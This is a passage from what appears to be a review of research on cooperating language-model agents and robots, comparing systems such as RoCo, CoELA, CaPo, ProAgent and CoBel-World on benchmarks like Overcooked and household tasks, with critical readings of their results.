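| Sort Cubes | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Move Rope | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sweep Floor | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Arrange Cabinet | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Make Sandwich | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Pack Grocery | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The single planner did better on four of the six tasks and averaged 0.81, compared with 0.75 for dialogue. Most of the margins of error are around 0.1, so the gap on Move Rope could easily be chance. The gaps on Sort Cubes and Pack Grocery are less likely to be chance, and one favors the planner while the other favors dialogue.

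On Sort Cubes, the single planner made mistakes when it tried to satisfy every arm's limits at once, while the agents worked out how to help one another. Splitting up the problem seems to have made this task easier. In Pack Grocery, two arms put groceries into a bin, and either can pick up any item, so they need little help from each other and gained little from talking. They do need a path through a crowded space, and the single planner was better at correcting individual points on the path after a failure.

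Removing the feedback lowered the average for dialogue from 0.75 to 0.56, even though Mandi and colleagues allowed these runs twice as many rounds. The agents could still talk, but they no longer learned why a plan had failed. A good part of RoCo's success therefore came from the program that checked the plans. Removing the history lowered the average to 0.53, mostly because of Sweep Floor and Make Sandwich. On Arrange Cabinet, though, the agents did better without it, perhaps because the old messages had misled them.

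Messages can mislead agents. In one failed run, Alice wrongly announced that the task was complete. Bob and Chad agreed, and all three waited for several rounds. The rules required everyone to speak before a final plan, but Bob and Chad had read Alice's message before writing their own, so the three opinions were not independent. If each agent had reported what it saw before reading the others' reports, one of them might have caught the mistake.

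Agents can also misjudge their own abilities. Mandi and colleagues wrote 57 questions about what an arm could do, such as which panels were out of its reach. The two versions of GPT-4 they tested answered 67% and 68% correctly. An agent that is wrong about its own reach may sincerely offer help it cannot give, and its teammates have no way to tell from the message. RoCo's checks catch many of these mistakes, but a team without such checks would discover them only when the arm failed.

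Plain language also lets a person join the team. Mandi and colleagues had a person take blocks out of cups so that a real robot arm could put them in a bin. The pair succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected the robot's mistakes, compared with 13 of 20 when the person did not. Most of the errors came from the system that recognised the blocks.

### Two agents in one body

*OPEx* (2024), by Shi, Sun and colleagues, controls a simulated household robot with an observer that describes the surroundings, a planner that divides the job into steps and an executor that carries them out. For tests in ALFWorld, a text-only version of a household benchmark, Shi and colleagues added a conversation between two agents that control the same robot, a reasoner that makes general plans and an actor that turns them into actions. The researchers argue that a single agent often struggles to judge when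 to stop planning and start acting.

Since there is only one body, the agents cannot collide, duplicate each other's work or arrive at different places. The reasoner's intentions matter to the actor only as instructions, as in CAMEL. Even so, Shi and colleagues present their results as evidence that dialogue between agents improves performance. On 134 household tasks, OPEx had a success rate of 73%, compared with 66% for ReAct, in which one agent alternates between written reasoning and actions. OPEx's rate rose to 78% with knowledge that an explorer agent had gathered by trying things out in the environment, and to 84% with knowledge supplied by people.

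One example is that the robot can hold only one object at a time. Without this knowledge, the system kept trying to pick up a second object and failed task after task. A single agent with this fact in its prompt would presumably stop making the mistake too.

Shi and colleagues introduced the dialogue and the knowledge together, and they don't make clear whether the version that scored 73% already included the reasoner and the actor. If it did, the comparison with ReAct is between two systems that differ in many ways besides whether agents talk. If it didn't, the rise from 73% to 78% mixes the effect of dialogue with that of knowledge. Either way, they never tested one agent with the knowledge and no dialogue. The rise from 78% to 84% is the cleanest result, because only the source of the knowledge changed, but it doesn't measure the effect of talking. Chance could also explain some of the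 differences, since seven percentage points on 134 tasks is nine or ten tasks.

Shi and colleagues changed their wording between versions of the paper. In the preprint's abstract, they credit a "multi-agent dialogue strategy". In the version published at the ACL conference in August 2024, they write instead of "a multi-agent design" within the planner. This is closer to what the results can support, though they still say the design improves performance. A short version they presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2024 includes the observer, planner and executor, but no reasoner or actor.

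Many agent systems share this difficulty. According to *AgentSpec*, a 2026 framework for building agents from interchangeable parts, developers tend to join reasoning, memory and other components so tightly that it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Deciding whether to speak

CAMEL and RoCo give every agent a turn to speak, whether or not it has anything useful to say. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents CoELA, a system designed to let agents stay quiet. It controls two robots that tidy a simulated house. Each robot sees only what is around it, and sending a message takes time it could spend moving.

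At each step, a CoELA agent updates its memory with what it has just seen. The memory holds a map, the progress of the task, the partner's last known state, and past actions and messages. The agent then drafts a message to its partner, and the language model chooses whether to send it or take another action, such as exploring the kitchen or picking up an apple.

Tambe's helicopter pilots also had to choose whether to send a message, but they followed a hand-written rule, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the model decide. Letting the model decide saves programmers some work but makes a decision to stay silent harder to explain. The model judges an actual message rather than the general idea of sending one, but the agent uses tokens on drafts it never sends.

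To decide well, an agent needs to know what its partner is doing. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which Alice saw Bob holding a container and a burger that they had to deliver together. She concluded that he might not know how to use the container and messaged him to put the burger inside, which he was already doing. Alice's model represented only whole tasks, such as fetching an object, and couldn't track Bob's smaller movements.

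In the main test, robots had to carry objects to a bed or another destination before time ran out. A robot running on hand-written rules delivered 43% of the objects alone, and two such robots delivered 61%. A rule-based robot paired with a CoELA agent delivered 69%, and two CoELA agents delivered 71%. Most of the improvement over two rule-based robots therefore appeared when the CoELA agent had a partner that presumably couldn't hold a conversation. This is more likely due to the CoELA agent's better planning than to better communication, although the agent may also have been good at working around its partner. Zhang and colleagues ran the CoELA teams only once because of the cost, so the two-point difference between those teams could be noise.

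### Agreeing on a longer plan

CoELA's agents discuss what to do next, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *CaPo* that agents should plan further ahead. Suppose Alice and Bob have to bring a mouse, a pen, a purse and a phone to the bed. Alice knows where the mouse and the pen are, Bob knows where the purse is, and nobody has found the phone. If they plan one step at a time, each is likely to pick up the nearest object, carry it over and come back for another. It would be better for Alice to put the mouse and the pen in a basket while Bob takes the purse and looks for the phone.

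CaPo makes the agents agree on such a plan before they move. The program picks one agent at random to write it. The other agent comments on the plan and says whether it is satisfied, and the first revises it, for up to three rounds. The comments help because the writer knows only what it has seen itself. In one discussion, Bob first offered to fetch the mouse from the living room, then suggested that Alice use a basket to carry more at once, and finally accepted the plan. The agents repeat this process whenever one of them finds a target object or finishes part of the job, but not when one enters a new room. If Alice finds the phone, for example, the new plan has her put it in the basket too.

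On the same carrying task, using exact information from the simulator about which objects were in view, two CaPo agents running on GPT-4 delivered 89% of the objects, compared with 85% for CoELA. The CoELA figure comes from the earlier paper, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 since then. With GPT-3.5 the gap was wider, 84% against 72%. Two rule-based robots delivered 75% in the same conditions, so with the weaker model CoELA did worse than fixed rules even though its agents talked to each other.

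Liu and colleagues also tried CaPo on three of RoCo's tasks. On Pack Grocery, it succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 44% for RoCo. That is still below the 82% that Mandi and colleagues reported for the planner that sees everything.

To see which part of the method helped, Liu and colleagues added its parts one at a time, using GPT-3.5:

| Version | Objects delivered |
|---|---|
| No shared plan | 73% |
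| One agent writes a plan, which then stays fixed | 74% |
| The agents discuss the plan, which then stays fixed | 77% |
| The agents discuss the plan and revise it as they go | 84% |

When Liu and colleagues ran the full system three times, it delivered 84%, 82% and 84%, so the first difference in the table is too small to mean much and the second is only suggestive. Revising the plan does seem to help, but every revision includes another discussion, in which the agents also tell each other what they have found. To test whether the conversation itself is necessary, one agent could revise the plan alone, using automatic reports of what both had seen.

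With only one round per discussion, the agents ended 79% of their discussions without agreement but still delivered 79% of the objects. Three rounds cut disagreements to 21% but raised deliveries only to 84%. Five rounds produced slightly more agreement but no more deliveries. The agents may have benefited mainly from the first exchange, in which each learns what the other has seen and where it is going.

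Talking also takes little time in the simulation. A message of 500 characters takes one of the robots' 3,000 frames, and all the discussions in a food-carrying task took about 56 frames, or less than 2% of the time. The simulation does not count the time the language model spends writing, which was around 20 seconds per discussion. On real robots this writing time would delay the work, although Liu and colleagues point out that moving between rooms often takes longer.

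### The same team without the talk

Liu and colleagues also tested CaPo with one to four agents on a set of household tasks. One agent needed 93 steps on average, two needed 51, three needed 46 and four needed 45. The fall from 93 to 51 is close to the halving that a perfect division of labour would give, but two silent agents might also have needed far fewer than 93 steps. Only a test with a silent pair could show how much the talking added.

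CAMEL, RoCo, OPEx and CaPo do not compare their agents with the same agents working without messages. For CAMEL and OPEx this comparison would make little sense, because an assistant without instructions has nothing to do, and the fair comparison is with one agent that does both jobs. For RoCo it would have been quite informative. The robots in its Make Sandwich task could coordinate without messages, although Mandi and colleagues assume that robots with different information cannot coordinate meaningfully unless they talk first. In this task, two arms add ingredients to a sandwich in a fixed order, and each can see and reach only the ingredients on its own side. Both know the recipe and can see the cutting board, so each could look at the top of the stack, add the next ingredient if it has it, and otherwise wait. The arms that talked succeeded in 80% of runs.

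Nobody knows whether GPT-4 would have found the rule by itself. Two copies that couldn't talk might both have waited, each expecting the other to go first, but a designer has to run the task without conversation to find out whether conversation is necessary.

The CaPo experiments include a rough test of how much discussing a plan helps. Liu and colleagues paired a CaPo agent with a CoELA agent, which doesn't discuss long plans, so the CaPo agent wrote and revised its plan alone. This pair delivered 84% of the objects, compared with 89% for two CaPo agents. The missing discussions might explain the difference, but the CoELA agent also plans differently.

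CoELA is the exception. Zhang and colleagues switched off communication between their two agents and saw no significant drop in performance, whereas removing the memory nearly doubled the number of steps the agents needed. They explain that messages took up time, and that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at modelling a partner or handling ambiguous language to make them worthwhile. It is also possible that the agents could already infer most of what they needed from seeing each other and the objects. Only the first explanation predicts that newer models should benefit from communicating. Both are uncertain because the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Later experiments remove communication on a larger scale.

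The result changed when one partner was a person. Eight volunteers did the same household tasks with different partners, in 80 trials altogether. They took longer with a CoELA agent that couldn't communicate than with one that could, and they rated their trust in the silent agent 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for the talking one. In one trial, the volunteer reported progress and suggested which rooms each should search, and the agent replied with its own plan and kept to it. Two CoELA agents run on the same model with the same prompts, so each may be fairly predictable to the other even in silence, an advantage the volunteers didn't have.

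## Systems that infer teammates' plans

CoELA's two robots finished household tasks about as fast without messages as with them, perhaps because each could infer what the other was doing from what it saw. Several research groups have since built agents that make this kind of inference as a separate step before acting.

### Two cooks and one pot

Most of these agents run the steps of a theory-of-mind prompt in a loop. A program describes the situation in words. The agent then forms a belief about what its teammate is trying to do, predicts the teammate's next action and chooses the best response. If the prediction was wrong, the agent corrects its belief.

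Researchers often test the loop on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Each cook can carry only one thing at a time. In a common version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, bring a dish, fill it and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup usually earns 20 points.

Suppose Rosa runs the loop and Finn, her teammate, plays by habit. The pot contains two onions. Rosa stands next to it with empty hands, the onion crate is four steps to her left, and the dishes are four steps to her right. Finn is at the crate. Rosa believes he is filling the pot, predicts he will bring the third onion, and sets off to fetch a dish. Finn brings the onion, and the soup starts cooking after four steps. If Rosa had ignored him, she would have fetched an onion that no longer fit in the pot.

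Now suppose Finn always leaves the onions to his partner. He walks away from the crate empty-handed to fetch a dish, while Rosa is also going to fetch one. If she compares her prediction with his behaviour only when she reaches the dishes, she has to walk eight steps to the crate and four back, so the third onion goes in after 16 steps. If she checks after every step, she turns round almost at once and the onion goes in after ten. A cook who ignored Finn would need eight steps. A wrong inference can therefore be worse than none, and the length of the delay depends on how soon the agent checks it.

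### ProAgent and unfamiliar partners

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this loop to play Overcooked. Its prompt explains the task, lists the skills a cook can use, such as filling a dish with soup, and gives worked examples. At each turn, the language model writes an analysis of the scene, guesses what the teammate intends to do, and picks a skill that complements the teammate's plan.

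A part called the Verificator then checks whether the cook can carry out the skill. If not, it prompts the model to work out step by step why the skill failed and choose again. Ordinary path-finding code turns the chosen skill into movements and steers around a teammate who blocks the way. When the teammate does something unexpected, the program either replaces the prediction in the agent's memory with the real action or keeps the prediction and marks it as wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that marking it lets the model analyze the cause of the mistake.

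Zhang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five agents that had learned Overcooked by reinforcement learning, which means playing many games and adjusting to the score. Such agents often learn conventions that only their training partners share, and then struggle with unfamiliar partners. ProAgent needs no training on the game. The researchers paired the six agents with one another in five kitchens, with five games per pair. ProAgent had the highest average score in all five kitchens from one starting position, and in three of the five from the other.

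ProAgent's lead varied a lot between kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 126 points against 96 for the next best agent. In Cramped Room, it was about level with the best trained agent, leading by one point from one position and trailing by two from the other. ProAgent did worst in Forced Coordination, where inferring a partner's plans ought to help most because the cooks work in separate areas and have to pass things to each other. It scored 50 points from one position and 31 from the other, where four of the five trained agents did better.

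Zhang and colleagues also paired the agents with models trained to imitate recorded human players. ProAgent beat the trained agents in four of the five kitchens, and its average was more than 10% above that of the best earlier method. Both tests show that a language model with a good program around it can work with unfamiliar teammates, but not how much the guess about the teammate contributes, because none of the competing methods used a language model.

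### Testing several hypotheses at once

ProAgent makes one guess at a time, while the agent in *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps several hypotheses about another player's strategy or skill, each written as a sentence. The language model uses each hypothesis to predict what that player will do next. The program then raises the value of the hypotheses whose predictions were correct and lowers the value of the others.

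Let *V* be a hypothesis's value and *r* its latest result, +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The program replaces *V* with *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*). Once *V* reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated and bases its plans on it. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row, which raise *V* to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76.

After that, one wrong prediction disqualifies a hypothesis. Even a perfect value of 1 falls to 0.4, and the hypothesis then needs two correct predictions to qualify again. Until it does, the agent by default uses its newest hypothesis, which may be untested. A hypothesis that is right 80% of the time has an average value of 0.6, and it has to be right 85% of the time to average 0.7. This strictness helps against an opponent who changes strategy mid-game, but it seems less suitable for a reliable teammate who occasionally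 makes a mistake. However, the code can also use the highest-valued hypothesis instead of the newest.

Suppose Rosa has two hypotheses about Finn, that he fills the pot or that he only serves. After he has walked past the crate four times, she plans as if he only serves and stops waiting for him to bring onions. ProAgent could reach the same conclusion from the failed predictions in its memory, but only if its language model detected the pattern.

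Cross and colleagues tested the agent on 30 scenarios in four games from the Melting Pot benchmark. The other players were bots whose strategies the agent had to work out as it played. It did better than three other language-model agents in most scenarios of every game, and better than two reinforcement-learning methods in three of the four games, although those methods had trained for a billion steps or more. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that scoring and refining the hypotheses mattered in the harder scenarios.

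Only one of the four games, a cooking task, is fully cooperative. The others are the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of a game similar to rock, paper, scissors, in which a player gains by exploiting an opponent's habits. This skill may not carry over to teamwork, where the partner is also adjusting. In a later head-to-head test without messages, both ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds fell behind.

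### Writing beliefs down

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) gave agents a written record of their beliefs. Three agents search five rooms for five bombs. Defusing each bomb takes one to three wire cuts in the right colour order, and the agents start with different wire cutters. Each agent sees only the room it is in and its teammates' locations, and learns what the others have found only if they report it in a message.

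The whole mission doesn't fit in the model's context, so each agent's context includes only the last two rounds. Li and colleagues therefore had one version of the agent keep a short note and update it after each observation. For example, the agent might change the sequence of bomb 1 from "unknown" to "red", and that entry stays until new information replaces it.

Three GPT-4 agents took an average of 28.3 rounds to defuse every bomb without this text, close to the limit of 30, and 12.3 rounds with it. A reinforcement-learning team took 11 rounds after 45 million steps of training, and a planner that could see everything took six.

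This is the largest improvement from written beliefs in any of these systems, but it probably has little to do with inferring what teammates intend. The example concerns a bomb rather than a teammate, and an agent that forgets the sequence after two rounds has to inspect the bomb again. The text also cut the share of invalid replies, such as attempts to inspect a bomb in a room that had none, from 28% to 14%. Both improvements are what one would expect if the text helped agents remember the building. Li and colleagues also report that written beliefs made agents more accurate when asked what their teammates knew, though better memory could explain that too. They ran only three trials per version, but a difference of 16 rounds is too large to be due to chance.

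### Partners who reason to different depths

So far Finn has played by habit. If he also runs the loop, he and Rosa are each trying to predict the other. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how this goes wrong, using a game in which two agents repeatedly choose A or B. They earn five points if they choose differently and nothing if they match.

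Mu and colleagues give each agent a depth of reasoning. An agent of depth 0 treats its partner as part of the scenery. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, and an agent of depth 2 assumes that its partner has depth 1. Suppose both agents have just chosen A:

- The depth-0 agent sees that its partner chose A, so it switches to B.
- The depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
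- The depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

Two depth-0 agents both switch, match again, and keep switching together for the rest of the game. Two depth-1 agents both stay and match forever. A pair with depths 0 and 2 also fails, because both agents switch. A pair succeeds only when one agent switches and the other stays, which happens whenever their depths differ by one.

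Agents running on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, behaved this way. Over 15 rounds, every pair whose depths differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points, and every other pair earned nothing. Random choices would have averaged 37.5 points, so those other pairs did worse than chance. Adding a second level of reasoning to a pair of depth-1 agents would have helped only if just one agent in the pair received it.

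The same pattern appeared when the agents had to pass each other on a small grid and when they cooked in Overcooked. In a symmetrical kitchen, matched pairs finished a soup in 44 to 51 steps on average, while mismatched pairs took 84 to 100, where 100 counts as a failure.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner's depth. It predicts the partner's next move at each of the three depths and counts the wrong predictions for each. One version always uses the depth with the fewest wrong predictions. This version earned 75 points with partners of depth 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of depth 1. The difference is one round, which the agent apparently lost by first assuming a partner of depth 0.

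Two copies of this version scored nothing, because they made the same assumption, collided, and revised it in the same way at the same time. A second version picks one of the imagined partners at random, with higher odds for those that have predicted correctly more often. Each wrong prediction multiplies an imagined partner's weight by about 0.37. If the real partner has depth 1, the other two imagined partners both predict wrongly in the first round, and the chance of picking the correct one rises from 33% to 58%. Two copies of this version scored 68 points because each draws separately, so the improvement came from randomness rather than better inference.

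Matching depths mattered less in a game with three options and more randomness in the model's answers. Mismatched pairs earned 41 to 66 points and one matched pair earned only 47, while random play would have earned 50. Mu and colleagues conclude that matching depths matters most when agents are highly rational and few choices are correct, but they changed the number of options and the randomness together, so either might be responsible. In Overcooked with a mixture of partners, the adaptive agent took 48 or 49 steps, depending on the version. A fixed-depth agent took 56 to 65, but a reinforcement-learning agent took 49, about the same as the adaptive one.

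### Beliefs as vectors

When Rosa writes "Finn is going for an onion", she states only one guess, although he might equally be going for a dish. *ToM2Vec* replaces the sentence with ten vectors, which are lists of numbers like those a language model uses internally. It argues that vectors can represent several possibilities at once.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by having two copies play together. The partner copy writes out its reasoning before it acts. A program takes ten vectors from that reasoning, one at the first token, one at the last, and one from the middle of each of eight chunks in between. The copy in training sees only its own side of the game and learns to produce ten vectors that resemble its partner's. The researchers never reward it for winning. Once trained, it first produces its ten vectors without access to the partner's reasoning,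 then reasons and acts in ordinary text.

They compared it with other methods that use the same model, in three Overcooked kitchens with 30 games each:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model without changes | 94.7 |
| Prompt to consider the partner's goals and next action | 96.4 |
| Prompt to take the partner's perspective first | 96.7 |
| Training to write a summary of the partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
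| Three attempts at each decision, then a majority vote | 98.7 |
| Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent | 98.9 |
| Ten learned vectors | 106.7 |
| Access to the partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 |

For this model, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer, with no special attention to the partner, did slightly better than either prompt that asked for theory of mind.

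Training an agent to write a summary used the same kind of information as the vectors but added only 2.9 points, compared with 12 for the vectors. This is the best evidence that the form of the belief matters. With perfect inference (last row), where the agent knew its partner's real plan, the gain was 23 points, a little more than one soup per game. The vectors achieved about half of that gain.

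The researchers also asked the agents to predict their partners' next action from six options. The unmodified model was right 55% of the time and the trained one 64%. To see whether the vectors respond to evidence, the researchers placed a partner halfway between the onions and the dishes. As the partner walked towards the dishes, the trained agent's vectors made reasoning about dishes more likely and reasoning about onions less likely. This is the loop's correction step, done without a written belief.

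The training also helped with unfamiliar partners. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, as the partner, the score rose by 17 points on average. Results outside Overcooked are weaker. In a negotiation game, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%. The researchers describe this as a significant improvement over all the alternatives, but none of their own statistical tests on deal success reached the usual threshold for significance. The vectors make the model take about 10% longer to answer. They also make mistakes harder to find, because a designer can spot an error in "Finn is going for an onion" but not in ten lists of numbers.

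### Speaking only when plans conflict

An agent that can predict its teammate can also judge whether the teammate needs to hear from it. Tambe's pilots judged this by estimating what their colleagues knew. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoBel-World, in which a language model makes these estimates.

Each agent writes its beliefs in a simple formal language. If Alice sees Bob with a banana, she records "Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana". If Bob tells her that he found an apple in the bedroom, she records "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom", which keeps what Bob thinks separate from what Alice knows. Before the task starts, the agents agree on which kinds of belief to record.

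At each step, the agent updates these beliefs, makes a plan, and predicts its partner's plan. It then checks for facts that only one of them knows and for actions that clash, such as both searching the same room. If it finds either, it sends a message with the missing facts and its own intention. Otherwise it acts without sending a message.

Wang and colleagues tested CoBel-World on the two household benchmarks that CoELA uses. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the robots delivered 85% of the objects, compared with 81% for CoELA and 79% for CaPo. They wrote 901 tokens of messages per task, compared with 2,512 for CoELA and 4,433 for CaPo. On a set of chores where the agents saw through simulated cameras, they needed 71 steps, compared with 99 for each of the other two systems. Wang and colleagues report that CoBel-World reduced communication by 64–79%, but their detailed results for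 three models show reductions of about 61% to 84%, all relative to CoELA, which communicates less than CaPo.

The token counts for these systems include only messages. Before an agent decides whether to speak, CoBel-World asks the language model to update two sets of beliefs, extend both into the future, and write a plan for each agent. An agent that thinks for thousands of tokens to avoid sending a 100-token message saves its teammate some reading but may well use more tokens in total.

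The performance gains don't have this problem, though they depend on how well Wang and colleagues ran the rival systems. CaPo beat CoELA in its own paper, but in Wang and colleagues' tests on the object-carrying benchmark, it did worse than CoELA with two open models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2. With both models, it also delivered fewer objects than two robots following fixed rules. On the household chores, it beat CoELA with DeepSeek-V3.2 but not with Qwen3-32B. CoBel-World beat the fixed rules with all three models, so it seems less sensitive to the choice of model than the other talking systems.

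The model's beliefs are sometimes wrong. After Alice wrote that she would keep exploring the office and carry objects to the bed, the model recorded a false belief that the bed was in the office. Bob once predicted that Alice would search the kitchen because food is usually found there, but the simulator doesn't place objects by that logic. Alice also once failed to act on a correct belief, going to search the office after noting that Bob was there.

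### Filtering messages by confidence

An agent's wrong belief harms only its own plan until it tells a teammate, who may then go to the wrong room. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has each robot check how confident it is before it sends a message. Two robots explore a simulated house, and each has three questions to answer, such as where somebody left a cushion. Each robot also knows the other's questions.

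When a robot sees an object, it asks a language model whether its partner should come and look. The model picks one of four answers: the object is the target, it suggests that the target is nearby, it is unrelated, or it is too common to mean anything. The probability the model assigns to its answer is used as a measure of confidence. The robot mentions an object only if the model picks one of the first two answers with confidence above a threshold. If no object qualifies, the robot sends no message.

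The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how much confidence to require. For instance, if a model gave the correct answer a score of at least 0.3 in 95 of 100 past cases, then keeping every answer that scores at least 0.3 should keep the correct one about 95% of the time, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues took their examples from 20 houses and chose much stricter thresholds, the 0.6 and 0.82 quantiles of the past confidence scores, which would let through only about the top 40% and 18% of scores. The method therefore works mainly as a strict filter, and its guarantee of including the correct answer matters less.

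On 420 questions in 70 other houses, the robots with the filter answered all their questions in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 for robots that explored by a fixed rule and sent no messages. These times include one second for each message. The filter robots' advantage was greater in larger houses.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the same robots without the filter, they did about as well as robots that used the same search method without communicating, so messages helped only when filtered. To test whether the filter helped only by shortening the messages, the researchers cut messages to the same length as the filtered ones by picking objects at random. The benefit disappeared again, so it must have come from the filter's choice of objects.

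This test is cleaner than most, but it concerns relevance more than intention. Each robot knows its partner's questions from the start and judges whether an object would help answer them. It doesn't predict which room its partner will enter next, so two robots could still search the same room at once.

### Rules prepared in advance

*Great Minds Think Alike* (2026) introduces Contextual Tacit Communication, a method that prepares coordination rules before the task starts. It compares what agents would choose separately with how a language model scores their choices as a team. Where the two disagree, the agents are likely to clash or duplicate each other's work, so the method turns the pattern into a plain-language rule. During the task, each agent looks up the rules that fit its situation and adds them to its prompt, without messaging its teammates.

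A rule might be that when two robots enter a house together, the one nearer the stairs takes the upper floor. Like the Leader and Follower labels for picking up balls, this rule can give two identical agents different tasks without either predicting what the other will do, provided both know which is nearer. The agents must also retrieve compatible rules from memory, which is less certain when they see different parts of the house and so search with different descriptions.

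The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks, including both that CoELA uses. They report better cooperation than the methods they compared it with, and less computing time than methods that send messages. If the rules work, they move the work of inferring a teammate's plan from every step of every task to a single preparation stage. The rules can't cover situations that never came up in preparation, so the agent has to guess in those cases.

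### How much the inference adds

Teams whose agents infer each other's plans well also tend to have better prompts, longer memory and more checks than the teams they are compared with, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that remove only the inference.

Zhang and colleagues tested ProAgent in Cramped Room with parts of the system removed. The full system scored 204. It scored 184 without the guess about the teammate's intention, and 100 when the written analysis of the scene was removed too. The explicit guess added 20 points, or one soup, while thinking in writing before acting added 84. Inference may contribute more than 20 points, because a model that writes "the other player is holding an onion" may infer the teammate's intention without being told to. Without the Verificator, which does the checking, the agent's success rate fell to 20%.

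Wang and colleagues removed parts of CoBel-World in the same way. On the set of household chores, the full system needed 52 steps. Replacing the formal language with ordinary sentences raised this only to 55, while removing the entire stage where agents update their beliefs and predict each other raised it to 68. But this stage also tracks where objects are, so removing it takes away the agent's memory of the house as well as its beliefs about its partner. Testing a version that kept the beliefs about objects but not those about the partner would separate the two effects.

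A team of one CoBel-World agent and one CoELA agent delivered 73% of the objects, compared with 63% for two CoELA agents and 80% for two CoBel-World agents. So one agent that reasons about its partner can help even if the partner doesn't do the same, although the CoBel-World agent may simply have planned its own route better.

An agent can also make good predictions and then ignore them, as Alice did when she followed Bob into the office. One way to test for this is to swap in a prediction from a different game. If the score doesn't fall, the agent wasn't using the prediction. *ToM2Vec* includes part of this test. It compares vectors from a partner's reasoning with vectors from the wrong kitchen or from a partner trying to sabotage the game. The correct vectors fitted the partner's real reasoning best in 98.6% of cases, so they carry information about that particular partner. But the paper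 measured only this fit, and didn't test whether an agent playing with the wrong vectors would deliver fewer soups.

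## Experiments with no message channel

Researchers can test inference on its own by removing every message channel. The agents then have only the task, their roles and whatever they can see of each other's work.

### Four games and 198 questions

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on four cooperative games. They played Overcooked, a game in which two agents trap an opponent in a maze by opening and closing doors, and another in which they repair generators while an opponent hunts them. The fourth game was Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build a sequence from 1 to 5 in each of five colours and can give only limited hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in a partner's hand. A hint cannot state a plan, so the partner has to work out why the player gave it.

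The researchers also picked 66 tricky moments from these games and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. The first tests whether the model understands the situation, the second whether it can tell what its partner intends or needs, and the third whether it can choose the best next move. In one Overcooked moment, the partner is about to put the third onion in the pot. A model might recognize that the pot will be full and infer that its partner needs no more onions, yet fail to choose fetching a dish as its next move.

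GPT-4-turbo, the best of the models, answered more than 80% of the situation questions correctly. Most models did worse on questions about intentions, though GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o still did well. The models were weakest at turning what they knew into a joint plan. On questions about the next move, even the best model scored below 40%, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

In Overcooked, where both cooks can see the whole kitchen, GPT-4-turbo beat agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of five kitchens. In Hanabi, it scored 13.3 points out of 25, while the trained agents scored about 24. Its Hanabi score fell to 10.3 without a step that asked it to interpret its partner's moves, and to 4.3 when the researchers also removed a step that made it check its own answer. Removing the check, which has nothing to do with the partner, lowered the score twice as much as removing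 the interpretation step.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, but Hanabi is still hard for language models. Hayler and colleagues report that the strongest language-model agents in a 2026 benchmark scored about 15 points, compared with more than 20 for experienced human players.

### Eight targets in ten steps

A poor score in Hanabi could come from bad memory, bad planning or misreading a partner. Yuan and colleagues therefore built DivvyBench, which reduces each step to choosing a target. One version uses the table of eight light and heavy balls described earlier. The other two follow the same rules, with drones surveying areas of a grid in one and robots searching places in an apartment in the other.

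The researchers call light balls competitive targets and heavy balls cooperative ones, although the agents share one goal in both cases. A mixed table has four of each. A run succeeds only if the two agents collect every ball within ten steps. A perfectly coordinated pair needs four steps for an all-light table, eight for an all-heavy one and six for a mixed one.

Both agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, with its long reasoning mode switched off. One agent's prompt called it the Leader and the other's called it the Follower. The researchers then compared their own method, Theory of Scene, with six other ways of reasoning:

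- ReAct, which reasons about what the agent sees and takes the most useful action
- the focal-point prompt of Aharon and colleagues, which asks for the option that stands out
- a coordination-friendly definition, or CFD, which Hayler and colleagues wrote to make agents reject arbitrary conventions
- three methods that model the partner: the ordinary theory-of-mind prompt, ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds

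The table shows the share of 150 runs in which the pair collected everything.

| Method | Light | Heavy | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 41% | 97% | 57% | 65% |
| Focal-point prompt | 47% | 42% | 50% | 46% |
| CFD | 57% | 67% | 36% | 53% |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| ProAgent | 69% | 72% | 35% | 58% |
| Hypothetical Minds | 66% | 62% | 47% | 58% |
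| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

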